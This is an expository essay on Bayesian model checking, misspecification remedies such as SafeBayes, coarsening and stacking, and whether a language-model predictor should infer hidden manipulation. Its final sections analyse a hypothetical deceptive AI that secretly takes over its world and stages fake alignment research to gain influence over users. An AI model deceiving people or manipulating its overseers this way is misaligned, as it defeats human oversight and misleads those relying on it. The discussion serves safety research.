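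Gelman does not think the posterior predictive p-value needs repair. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), he says that it is simply the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the real data, and asks whether the goal is to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how they fail. In an abstract reprinted on Mayo's blog as *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), he adds that a low-powered check just picks out an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically.

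That is a good answer for someone who only wants to know the quantity, since 24.9 is a sound estimate however bad the prior was. But a person who has just seen a nearly impossible observation usually wants to know whether the beliefs behind the prior deserve any further trust, and it is a poor answer to that question.

### A bad prior or a bad data model

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish two faults that Box's overall check does not separate. In the first, the data are surprising under every hypothesis in the model. In the second, called *prior–data conflict*, some hypothesis accounts for the data well but had very little prior probability. Bayes' rule will shift belief to that hypothesis if enough data arrive. But if every hypothesis in the model is wrong, more data won't fix it, and someone has to look for a new model.

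They separate faults in the data model from faults in the prior with a *minimal sufficient statistic*, the shortest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to θ. For independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, it is the number of heads. They prove that once the value of this statistic is known, the probabilities of the remaining details, such as the order of the flips, do not depend on the prior. The order can therefore test only the data model, and the number of heads should be used to test the prior. If the order shows that the flips aren't independent, there is no point in testing the prior.

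In their example, the prior for the coin's bias is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 20, and so a mean of 0.2. One head in ten flips gets a check value of 0.74. Nine heads get 0.00012, which is a clear conflict between prior and data, and the posterior mean is then 0.4. If the coin really does land heads 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 flips with 900 heads would bring the posterior mean to 0.88, and the bad prior would hardly matter. More data would not help with Lindley's alternating digits. Fifty ones in 100 digits agree with a prior centred on one half, and the model would keep giving even odds for the next digit however long the alternation continued.

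A uniform prior over a coin's bias can never conflict with the observed number of heads, because it makes every number equally probable. The data model can still be wrong, though.

### Data that nobody saw

Many Bayesians distrust all of these checks. In *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, Gelman summarises the view he opposes as the belief that a rival can replace a model but a significance test can never falsify it. Sober's claim that improbable observations can only favour one hypothesis over another leads to the same conclusion.

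The other complaint is that these checks add up the probabilities of results that never happened. Arbital considers a coin that lands HHHHHT. If the researcher planned to flip until the first tail, the probability that a fair coin would take six flips or more is 1/32, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the researcher planned exactly six flips, the probability of one tail or none is 7/64, which is above the threshold. Only the researcher's intention differs, and it doesn't affect the likelihoods. A fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 1/64, and a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1 gives it 1/42 (Arbital's figure of 1/30 is a slip), so under either plan the evidence favours an unknown bias by about 1.5 to 1. The LessWrong essay *likelihood not pvalue faq* recommends reporting likelihoods for this reason.

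Evans and Moshonov's check also depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. Suppose a coin lands tails 99 times and then heads, and the prior on its chance of heads is uniform. The check gives 1 if the plan was to flip 100 times and 0.01 if the plan was to stop at the first head, although the posterior is the same in both cases. Evans and Moshonov reply that the uniform prior is less sensible under the second plan, because it puts probability on chances of heads near zero, and the experiment would never end if the coin never landed heads.

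Box accepts that only the observed data matter for estimation within a model, but he thinks this principle doesn't apply to criticizing the model. Judging whether a model could plausibly have produced these data requires knowing what else it might have produced.

Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defend model checking as a step that Bayes' rule does not include and cannot replace. They distinguish an idealised Bayesian agent, which is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, from the scientist who uses the agent as a tool without believing this. The agent can only redistribute probability among its hypotheses, so the scientist has to inspect the results from outside. Gelman and Shalizi say that adding a catch-all hypothesis doesn't solve this, and cite Fitelson and Thomason on how much difference it could make.

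Their historical example is physics around 1900. Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies had shown that Newtonian physics would have to change, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist. Kuhn, as Salmon used him, would say that physicists still didn't abandon Newtonian physics. Both claims can be right, because physicists can keep using a theory they no longer believe.

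They also describe their own work on American elections. They first fitted a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much wider voting gap between rich and poor in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

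Gelman and Shalizi check a model to learn how it fails and whether that spoils the conclusions they care about. They already take every model in social science to be false, so they don't learn that from a failed check. With enough data, any of these models will fail. If a coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time, the number of heads after about six million flips will typically be five standard deviations above what we'd expect from a fair coin, but few gamblers would care about so small a bias.

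The journal printed several replies. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that a posterior shows only which of the available parameter values are "less bad", but thinks the checking should be done within Bayesian statistics. Gelman's list of the replies includes another defence of fully Bayesian checking, by Richard Morey, Jeffrey Rouder and Jan-Willem Romeijn, the co-author of open-minded Bayesianism.

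These critics have a point, because the choice of statistic usually reflects some idea of what else might be true. A scientist counts switches between zero and one because she suspects that successive digits depend on each other. But a vague suspicion is enough for her to count the switches, while a Bayesian comparison would require a stated rival model with a likelihood and a prior.

A model can also pass a check that no plausible rival would have failed. For example, a sequence of alternating zeros and ones always passes a check on the number of ones. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) proposes testing whether data simulated from one model would pass a check designed for another. If they would, passing that check is no reason to prefer either model. Mayo's demand for severe tests rests on the same idea.

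### Reading a failed check

A check value is not the probability that the model is true, so judging whether the model is faulty still requires a prior. This prior is about how often models like this one fail, for which there may be records. Suppose one model in 100 has a serious fault, and half of the faulty ones would give a value as low as the 0.0013 in Box's example. A value that low then makes a fault about 80 per cent probable. If only one model in 1,000 is faulty, the probability is 28 per cent, and luck is still the better explanation.

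Nor does a failed check identify the faulty assumption, which in OPERA's case was about the clock and not the speed of light.

The remaining worry is that someone who searches a data set for oddities will find one. In an example from Arbital, a critic points out that a sequence of flips begins with a palindrome of four letters followed by a palindrome of five, which had only a one in 16 chance. A rough correction is to multiply the check value by the number of equally natural checks someone might have tried. After 100 heads in a row, a check on the number of heads gives about 10^-30 for a fair coin, which would still be about 10^-21 after correcting for a billion such checks. A critic could also get 10^-30 for any jumbled sequence of 100 flips by checking for that exact sequence, but there are 2^100 checks of that kind, so the corrected value is 1, which is not surprising.

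## What does Bayes' rule do when every hypothesis is false?

A failed check can show that a model is wrong without suggesting a better one, so a statistician may have to keep using a model they no longer believe. A model is *misspecified* when no hypothesis in its hypothesis space is true. Bayes' rule then moves probability towards whichever false hypothesis predicts the data best, as it did towards the fair die after ten sixes. With enough data, this may produce a good approximation, but it may also leave the reasoner almost certain of something false.

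### The closest false hypothesis

Suppose the true probability of each outcome x is p(x), and a hypothesis gives it q(x). The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the hypothesis from the truth is:

D = Σ p(x) × log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

This divergence is the average number of bits per observation by which the hypothesis scores worse than the truth on the logarithmic score from the earlier test. It is zero only if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability. If a coin is fair, the divergence is 0.029 bits for the hypothesis of 60 per cent heads and 0.208 bits for the hypothesis of 75 per cent heads.

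Over many independent observations, the odds between two false hypotheses change at a rate set by the difference in their divergences. Here the difference is 0.178 bits per flip, so 100 flips with 50 heads multiply the odds of 60 per cent relative to 75 per cent by about 230,000.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a version of this result for very flexible models, such as those that allow a curve to take almost any shape. It requires, roughly, that the prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis and that the model isn't too complex. One consequence is that a scientist who wrongly assumes that errors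 are normal can still learn the right curve.

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence may not be the most useful one, however. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in 1,000 flips and otherwise gives heads and tails equally often. Hypothesis A makes heads and tails equally likely but gives the edge a probability of 10^-100. Hypothesis B gives the edge its true probability but makes heads three times as likely as tails. In a typical 1,000 flips, the heads and tails multiply the odds on A by about 10^63, and the single edge landing divides them by 10^97. The posterior therefore concentrates on B, although anyone betting on heads or tails would do much better with A.

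### A fair coin judged by two false hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and gives them equal priors. Both hypotheses have a divergence of 0.208 bits from the true distribution, so neither is closer to it.

Each head multiplies the odds on the 75 per cent hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. In 100 flips of a fair coin, heads or tails will lead by at least ten about 37 per cent of the time, and this reasoner will then be at least 99.998 per cent sure of a false hypothesis that is no better than its rival.

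More flips make this worse, because the typical lead grows as the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips it is about 100, and the odds are about 5 × 10^47 to 1. The lead also keeps returning to zero, so a reasoner who was nearly certain of the 75 per cent hypothesis will at some point be nearly certain of the 25 per cent one. Berk gave an example in which the posterior likewise never converges.

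In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen analyse the same problem with hypotheses of 20 and 80 per cent. They mention Ziheng Yang's conjecture that this effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees can be overconfident.

Someone who knows that both hypotheses are false can't read 99.998 per cent as the probability that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, suggest reading such a figure as a belief about which hypothesis is closest to the truth. On that reading, the figure would still be badly wrong here, because the two hypotheses are equally close.

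If one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others, Bayes' rule will come to favour it, but more slowly than it would favour a true one. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. After 50 flips there is still a 10 per cent chance that the 75 per cent hypothesis is not ahead. If that hypothesis were exactly true, the chance would be about one in 8,000.

For this coin the remedy is easy. A reasoner who allows every bias between 25 and 75 per cent will settle on one half.

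### A coin that alternates

Allowing every bias doesn't help if the flips aren't independent. Lindley's scientist, who treated alternating digits as flips of a coin with an unknown bias, kept giving the next digit roughly even odds. If the prior spreads probability evenly over all biases, the probability of heads after h heads in n flips is:

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

For a coin that lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on, the predicted probability of heads is exactly 1/2 after every even number of flips. After an odd number it is slightly above 1/2, but the next flip is always tails. So the prediction approaches 1/2, and whenever it differs from 1/2, it favours the wrong side. Meanwhile, the posterior becomes very narrow. After 1,000 flips, it puts 95 per cent of its probability on biases between 47 and 53 per cent.

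Suppose a gambler wins $2 for each correct call of this coin and loses $1 for each wrong one. The gambler uses the formula to call the likelier side, and calls tails when the two sides are equally likely. The first flip is heads, so the gambler loses $1. The formula now gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the gambler calls heads, and the next flip is tails. The gambler loses every round, but after each loss still expects to win at least 50 cents on the next one.

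A bias of one half predicts this coin at least as well as any other bias, so Bayes' rule has found the best hypothesis available, but that hypothesis is still useless for betting on the next flip.

### Uncertainty of the wrong size

A posterior can also settle on a good value but misstate its uncertainty. With plenty of data and a correct model, a range holding 95 per cent of the posterior probability will usually contain the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this guarantee fails when the model is false. The range is in the right place, but its width depends on the variability the model assumes instead of the data's actual variability.

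In one example, the model assumes that readings have a standard deviation of 1, and only the mean is unknown. After n readings, the 95 per cent range for the mean extends 1.96/√n on either side of their average. If the readings really have a standard deviation of 3, the range contains the true mean only 49 per cent of the time, and if the standard deviation is 10, only 16 per cent. Collecting more readings narrows the range but doesn't change these percentages.

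### A posterior that overlooks the best hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen found a more serious failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. They generated each value of Y from four variables:

Y = 0.1 × (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4) + noise

The noise was normal with variance 1/40. The reasoner had 50 candidate variables and compared models that used none of them, the first one, the first two, and so on. Its prior favoured models with fewer variables. When the data came from this equation, Bayes' rule did very well.

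In a second version, they flipped a fair coin for each data point. On heads, all the variables and Y were zero. On tails, they used the same equation as before but doubled the noise variance to 1/20, so that it still averaged 1/40 over all the points. Every model assumed the same noise variance at every point, so all were now false. But the model with four variables still contained the right coefficients and the right average variance, and it had the smallest divergence.

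The posterior instead put most of its probability on models with many more variables. Over the first 100 points or so, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best available hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many it might never recover. The experiment doesn't prove this, although Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial problem.

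The extra zeros cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the line that the reasoner is trying to find. With equal weights, the two false hypotheses about the fair coin give an average prediction of 50 per cent heads, which is exactly right. In the regression, the posterior also averaged over many bad hypotheses. This average predicted the zeros so precisely that, in the logarithmic score, it more than made up for its poor predictions elsewhere. It therefore scored better than the best single hypothesis while giving worse estimates of Y.

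The reasoner could notice this. If the model and prior are right, the probability that the average prediction beats the true hypothesis by K or more units of logarithmic score (using natural logarithms) is at most e^-K. After about 90 data points, the average was ahead of the best hypothesis by more than 30 units. By the reasoner's own model, the probability of predicting that much better than the true hypothesis was below one in ten trillion.

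### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With η at 1/2, the 55 heads in the coin example give odds of 3^5, or 243 to 1, instead of 59,049 to 1. But if one of the hypotheses is true, the reasoner learns more slowly, needing twice as many flips to reach the same odds.

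Someone has to choose η. An obvious idea is to pick the value that makes the average predictions score best, but in these experiments it selected values close to 1, because that score rewards the very averaging that caused the problem. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm changes the score:

1. Choose a list of candidate powers, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on.
2. For each power, go through the data in order, calculating the posterior from the earlier observations only.
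3. Score every hypothesis separately on the next observation, and average those scores using the posterior as weights.
4. Add up the averages, and choose the power with the smallest total.

If θ stands for a hypothesis and y_i for the i-th observation, the total is:

total(η) = Σ average over θ of [−log P(y_i | θ)]

Ordinary Bayesian prediction averages the hypotheses' probabilities and then takes the logarithm. When the 25 and 75 per cent hypotheses have equal weights, the log loss for a head is therefore 1 bit. SafeBayes instead calculates the loss for each hypothesis, 2 bits for the first and 0.42 for the second, and then averages them to get 1.21 bits, so errors that cancel between the hypotheses do not reduce the loss.

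In the experiment with the extra zeros, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points as it did with a correct model, which is as good as one could hope for when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than Bayes' rule in the main experiment. In a related test that fitted curves to 100 points, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4.

The method takes a lot of computation because it requires a new posterior for every candidate power at every observation. The proof that it finds the best hypothesis also requires a limit on how large a likelihood ratio can be, which models with normal errors don't satisfy. The method also doesn't reliably help with the fair coin, because both hypotheses have an average log loss of 1.21 bits per flip. Every power therefore has the same expected total loss, and which one ends up with the lowest total depends on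 chance.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou also argue that a single learner in Berk's setting may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule. Earlier work had mostly found such benefits when the learner faced someone who might respond strategically.

### Allowing for data that are slightly off

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from a different idea. If the model is only approximately right, the reasoner shouldn't condition on the model having produced exactly these data. They should condition on it having produced data *close* to these. Miller and Dunson measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence and treat the allowed distance as unknown, with an average of 1/α. The resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately:

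prior × likelihood^(1 / (1 + n/α))

The power shrinks as the number of observations n grows, so the data never count for more than α observations. This matters for the fair coin, because a fixed power only delays extreme odds. The table gives the odds on the leading hypothesis for a typical lead of √n.

| Flips | Typical lead | Bayes' rule | Fixed power of 0.2 | Coarsened, α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
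| 100 | 10 | 59,049 | 9 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5 × 10^47 | 3.5 billion | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10^477 | 3 × 10^95 | 1.03 |

The coarsened odds approach 1, which is the sensible verdict on two equally bad hypotheses.

Miller and Dunson give an example that compares two hypotheses: a coin is exactly fair, or its probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the coin is fair, but recording errors make it appear to land heads 51 per cent of the time. To tolerate errors of about 2 percentage points, the reasoner sets α to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. With equal priors, after 100,000 flips Bayes' rule gives the fair-coin hypothesis a probability of about one in 2 million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96 per cent. If the apparent rate is 56 per cent, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior gives the fair-coin hypothesis a probability of 0.4 per cent.

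The reasoner's uncertainty would hardly fall any further, no matter how many more coin flips it saw. Miller and Dunson acknowledge this as the main disadvantage of their method, because a reasoner whose model is more accurate than feared will stay more uncertain than necessary. They also think some lasting uncertainty is appropriate when the data may be corrupt.

Coarsening is most useful when the hypotheses are meant to explain the data and not just predict them. In another of Miller and Dunson's examples, the data come from two groups whose distributions are slightly lopsided, but the model assumes each group is normally distributed. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior adds more and more groups to fit the lopsided shapes, while the coarsened posterior stays at two.

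The reasoner still has to choose α, and outside simple examples there may be no obvious tolerance to start from. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026) note in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* that finding a suitable value can mean running a slow simulation dozens of times. They find that coarsening often works well, but say it has no formal guarantee of correctness and fails in some simple cases.

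### Learning about a quantity without a model

Sometimes the reasoner only wants to know one quantity, such as the median waiting time at a clinic, and has no credible model of the data as a whole. Bissiri and colleagues replace the likelihood with a *loss function*, which measures how badly a value θ fits an observation x:

posterior ∝ prior × exp[−w × loss(θ, x)]

The weight w determines how much each observation counts. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and w is 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. To estimate a median, a suitable loss is the distance between θ and x, because the median is the value with the smallest average distance from the data.

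They derive the formula by choosing the posterior that minimises its expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They require that updating on two observations one after the other gives the same result as updating on both at once. They prove that the penalty must then be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, and the formula follows.

The choice of loss can matter a great deal when an observation is extreme. Suppose the reasoner is comparing medians of 10 and 12 minutes, and one patient waits 1,000 minutes. That wait is 990 minutes from the first median and 988 from the second, so the odds on 12 minutes rise by a factor of e^(2w), the same factor as after a wait of 12 minutes. A model with normal errors and a standard deviation of 1 minute would multiply the odds on a centre of 12 minutes by about 10^859.

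But the result depends on w. If w is 0.5, the long wait multiplies the odds by 2.7, and if w is 2, it multiplies them by 55. Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to choose w, such as making the posterior ranges match the confidence intervals of ordinary statistics, but recommend none over the others. In the earlier example, where the readings had a true standard deviation of 3 and not 1, estimating the spread from the data would give the log-likelihood a weight of about 1/9, which makes the 95 per cent range the right width.

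### Combining predictions when no model is believed

A reasoner who needs only good predictions doesn't have to decide which hypothesis is closest to the truth. The usual Bayesian method averages the models' predictions, weighting each model by its posterior probability. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, point out that if every model is false, this average eventually puts all its weight on the single closest one. The weights are also sensitive to priors that seem unimportant. Suppose one of a model's parameters almost certainly lies between −1 and 1. Widening that parameter's vague prior from a scale of 10 to 100 hardly changes the model's predictions, but divides the model's posterior odds by about ten.

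*Stacking* chooses the weights for their predictive performance. The statistician leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability it gives to the missing one. The weights w1, w2 and so on must add up to 1, and none may be negative. Stacking picks the ones that maximise:

Σ log [w1 × P(y_i | the other data, M1) + w2 × P(y_i | the other data, M2) + …]

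After 55 heads in 100 flips, stacking gives the 75 per cent hypothesis a weight of 0.6 and the 25 per cent hypothesis a weight of 0.4. The combined prediction is 55 per cent heads, and its divergence from the fair coin is 0.007 bits. Bayes' rule gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for the 75 per cent hypothesis, so the prediction is 75 per cent heads, and its divergence is 0.208 bits.

Yao and colleagues test both methods on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, using eight candidate distributions with the same variance and whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the data grow, Bayesian averaging settles on the candidate with mean 3, while stacking mixes several and predicts better. Adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 shifts Bayesian averaging towards it, because each copy gets its own share of the prior, but doesn't change stacking's predictions.

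But no mixture of these candidates is exactly right. A mixture of 60 per cent of the third and 40 per cent of the fourth has the correct mean but a variance of 1.24. Yoo (2018) also stresses in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that a weighted mixture can't reproduce a truth that arose in some other way. Stacking can also be unstable when there are few data. Yao and colleagues found that its estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than about five observations per unknown quantity. The weights also don't measure how likely each hypothesis is to be true.

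### Which methods can reveal a false model?

Coarsening and general Bayesian updating only reduce the effects of misspecification. The reasoner decides in advance how far to trust the model or how much weight to give each observation, and cannot tell from the resulting posterior alone whether that caution was necessary.

SafeBayes can help detect that the model is wrong. If it chooses a power well below 1, the posterior has probably been spreading its weight over hypotheses that make conflicting predictions, and Grünwald and van Ommen regard the method as partly a predictive check. Even for the fair coin, where the chosen power is uninformative, the extra loss from scoring the hypotheses separately is a clue. This loss is highest when the two hypotheses have equal weights, which happens whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal. In 10,000 flips, that happens about 80 times on average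 with a fair coin, but only about once with a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time.

If the 75 per cent hypothesis were true, its stacking weight would approach 1 as the flips accumulated, so a weight that stays near one half after thousands of flips suggests that neither hypothesis is true. This is less reliable when two models make nearly the same predictions, because stacking can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

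Neither SafeBayes nor stacking would detect the alternating coin if every hypothesis treats the flips as independent. Once the run is long enough, the posterior for the bias is tightly concentrated around one half, so SafeBayes finds no conflict and leaves the power at 1. Stacking any set of biases also predicts about one half. The earlier check that counted switches would reveal the problem, but the gambler will keep losing until someone adds a hypothesis that predicts the switches.

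## Should a predictor given an unlikely input infer that someone is manipulating it?

A statistician whose model fails a check can inspect the instrument, but a *predictor*, a system trained to predict the next observation, has only its input and what it learned in training. Developers first train language models as predictors, using a vast collection of text, until they give good probabilities for each next word. If the input describes something to which the predictor assigned almost no probability, the best continuation depends on how such an input probably came about.

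### From the input back to the world

Suppose a text says that somebody will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow. To continue it well, a predictor should assign a high probability to the treasure having already been in the ground yesterday. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Conditioning Predictive Models* to show how a later observation changes the probabilities of earlier events. They treat the predictor as a Bayesian with hypotheses about the world and about a "camera", their name for whatever turns the world into data. A language model's camera includes people writing text, websites publishing it, and developers collecting and filtering it.

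If W1, W2 and so on are the possible worlds, the prediction is an average over them:

P(next | input) = P(next | W1, input) P(W1 | input) + P(next | W2, input) P(W2 | input) + …

Under Bayes' rule, the probability a predictor gives each explanation depends on what other information it has. If the input says that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a predictor with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A predictor with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might give more probability to an earthquake, which even a very good predictor could not have foreseen.

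Like a newspaper reader, the predictor never observes the event itself. Camera footage of a diamond in a vault would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens.

No one has shown that language models literally calculate this way. When a reader asked about it, a member of Hubinger's team replied that the backward inference is only a "conceptual handle" for thinking about how a predictor might work. The inference is correct for an ideal predictor, but a real one may only approximate it.

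### Five other ways to get the same input

Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictors for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A user would show the predictor documents from a world in which researchers had made great progress, and it would predict what those researchers wrote next. But the more progress the documents describe, the less likely they are to be genuine, and the more likely other explanations become.

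One explanation for an unlikely input is that it is fiction. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a real book, but it would also suit an April Fools' joke. Another explanation is that somebody wrote the input as a prompt, to find out what a predictor would say next. The training data probably contains examples of prompts, so a predictor can learn what they look like. It might then continue with a longer prompt instead of the research the user wanted.

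The input might also be the predictor's own earlier output, since users often feed a model's text back into it. If the predictor is predicting itself, whatever it outputs next is correct, so accuracy no longer determines what it should output.

The observations could come from a simulation. A video with slight violations of the laws of physics is more likely to be an animated film than a recording. A predictor might also assign some probability to all its data coming from a simulated world, whose operators could change what happens next.

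The remaining explanation is that an AI produced the input. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which probably came from exceptional human players if it was played in 1990 but almost certainly came from a computer if it was played in 2022. As AI systems improve, excellent work of any kind becomes evidence that an AI produced it. In one of their trials, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer".

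Attributing an unlikely input to an AI would be harmless if the AI were honest. The concern is a deceptive AI, far more capable than people, that arranged the evidence to influence whoever reads the prediction. The predictor could suspect such an AI without having seen any text by one. It only has to give its existence a nonzero probability, as Cromwell's rule recommends.

### The odds of a hidden manipulator

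*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) quantifies this worry. It describes an AI that has secretly taken over its world and stages a thousand years of fake alignment research, in case people in another world use a predictor to look at its world and copy the results. They would then be copying text that the AI wrote to gain influence over them.

Let M be the hypothesis that such a manipulator exists, and let x be the probability of the observed event E without one. The essay assumes that a manipulator would foresee which event the users will ask about and make it happen with a probability of about 1. The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives:

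odds(M | E) = odds(M) × P(E | M) / P(E | not M) = odds(M) × 1/x

If the prior odds of a manipulator are 10^-6 and a manipulator would almost certainly produce the observed event, manipulation is more likely than not whenever the event's natural probability is below about one in a million. For an event with a natural probability of 10^-8, the posterior odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of manipulation.

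The essay concludes from this that users should never ask about an event whose probability is below the prior odds of manipulation multiplied by the odds that some other plan would succeed. If the other plan has a 20 per cent chance of success (odds of 1 to 4) and the prior odds of manipulation are the same as before, the limit is 2.5 × 10^-7. At that limit the odds of manipulation are 4 to 1, so the prediction has only a 20 per cent chance of being genuine and is no better than the other plan. According to the essay, anyone who went near the limit would need extraordinary confidence in their estimates.

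### Would a manipulator choose this input?

A reader of the essay noticed how much depends on the manipulator foreseeing the event. If it has only a probability p of bringing about this particular one, the formula becomes:

odds(M | E) = odds(M) × p/x

If p is 10^-4 and the other numbers are unchanged, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 100 instead of 100 to 1. If p is smaller than x, the event is evidence *against* a manipulator. Hubinger and colleagues make the same correction in a footnote, noting that the limit on safe conditions falls in proportion.

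This is Laplace's distinction between a witness who picks a wrong ticket at random and one with an interest in number 79. The correction is essential when x is the probability of an exact text. Even an ordinary page has a tiny probability, as does any long sequence of coin flips, and a manipulator would also have been very unlikely to write exactly those words. Assuming that p is about 1 makes sense only for a broad event, such as the publication of some convincing solution to a famous problem.

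The reader suggested exploiting this by choosing at random among ten equally useful requests, so that a manipulator could guess the choice at most a tenth of the time. The reply to this comment shows why randomizing may achieve little. Suppose there are four useful events, each with a natural probability of 1/8, and only one can happen. A manipulator that guesses which one the user will request will be right with probability 1/4, so if the requested event happens, the odds of manipulation double. If the user instead asks for *any* of the four, the natural probability is 1/2 and a manipulator would certainly satisfy the request, so the odds again double.

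So randomising has the same effect as asking for something less specific. The respondent called this a hunch and wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the tactic. In the numerical example, a p of 10^-4 would fit a manipulator choosing at random among 10,000 equally useful events. If each has a natural probability of 10^-8 and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens naturally is 10^-4, which is much less suspicious than 10^-8.

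### Manipulation has other competitors

The calculation compares manipulation only with the event having happened naturally. Odds of 100 to 1 against the natural explanation don't make manipulation probable if fiction or a prompt explains the input better. The next table adds fiction and prompts, with made-up numbers. Before the input arrives, the probability that somebody writes it is 10^-5 as fiction and 10^-6 as a prompt. The probability that the deceptive AI produces it is 10^-10, the prior of 10^-6 times the 10^-4 chance that the AI chooses this input.

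| Natural probability | It really happened | Fiction | Prompt | Deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10^-6 | 8% | 83% | 8% | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10^-8 | 1 in 1,100 | 91% | 9% | 1 in 110,000 |
| 10^-12 | 1 in 11 million | 91% | 9% | 1 in 110,000 |

In the last row, a deceptive AI is 100 times as probable as the event, but its probability is still below one in 100,000. The more ordinary explanations gain the most probability, as they did in Jaynes's telepathy example.

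The input's natural probability, x, is easy to underestimate. Hubinger and colleagues admit that a predictor might explain surprisingly good research by some unspecified difference in the world, such as the whole field being further along than it seemed. Suppose this has a one in 100,000 chance of being true, and would give the input a probability of one in ten. This possibility alone adds 10^-6 to x, which was 10^-8. Even if a manipulator were certain to produce the input, the odds of manipulation would fall from 100 to 1 to about even. Hubinger and colleagues conclude in a footnote that such possibilities could limit both how improbable the input is and how strange the predictions become.

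The same issue came up in a dispute in the comments on Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). Jermyn had imagined a world that bans most computing and studies alignment for 2,000 years. One reader thought such a world was more likely to come from a deceptive AI putting everyone through "a bunch of weird dances" than from an eccentric religion. Someone asked in reply why that should be more likely than humans happening to do something weird. The question is fair, because people have organised themselves in many strange ways without any AI. A society's strangeness alone doesn't show that anyone is controlling it.

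### More evidence, better labels, smaller requests

Hubinger and colleagues recommend supplying more observations to make fiction a less likely explanation. The user could show the predictor the textbook online on several days, none of them April Fools' Day, along with technical reviews from other sources and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers.

Suppose this extra material would certainly exist if the event was real or if a capable AI had faked it, but only one in a million works of fiction or prompts would include it. In the third row of the table, where the natural probability is 10^-8, the material raises the probability that the event really happened from one in 1,100 to 99 per cent. In the last row, it raises the probability of a *deceptive AI* to 89 per cent, because it nearly rules out innocent fakes and leaves an AI that can fake all the evidence as the main explanation.

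More detail can also do harm by making the story less likely. Jermyn describes scenarios for testing whether an imagined AI researcher is secretly hostile, and recommends leaving out as much as possible so that nothing seems wrong. An extra detail is worth giving a predictor only if it favours the intended explanation over its rivals by enough to make up for its own improbability.

Trustworthy labels recording each text's date and web address might help with both fiction and prompts. If every genuine article from a journal carries the journal's address but only one fake in 10,000 does, seeing the address multiplies the odds that the article is genuine by 10,000. The developers would have to keep the labels in the training data accurate, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that they commit to this openly. Users could still attach invented labels to their requests, as long as the predictor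 has learned to predict only the kind of data its developers collect for training.

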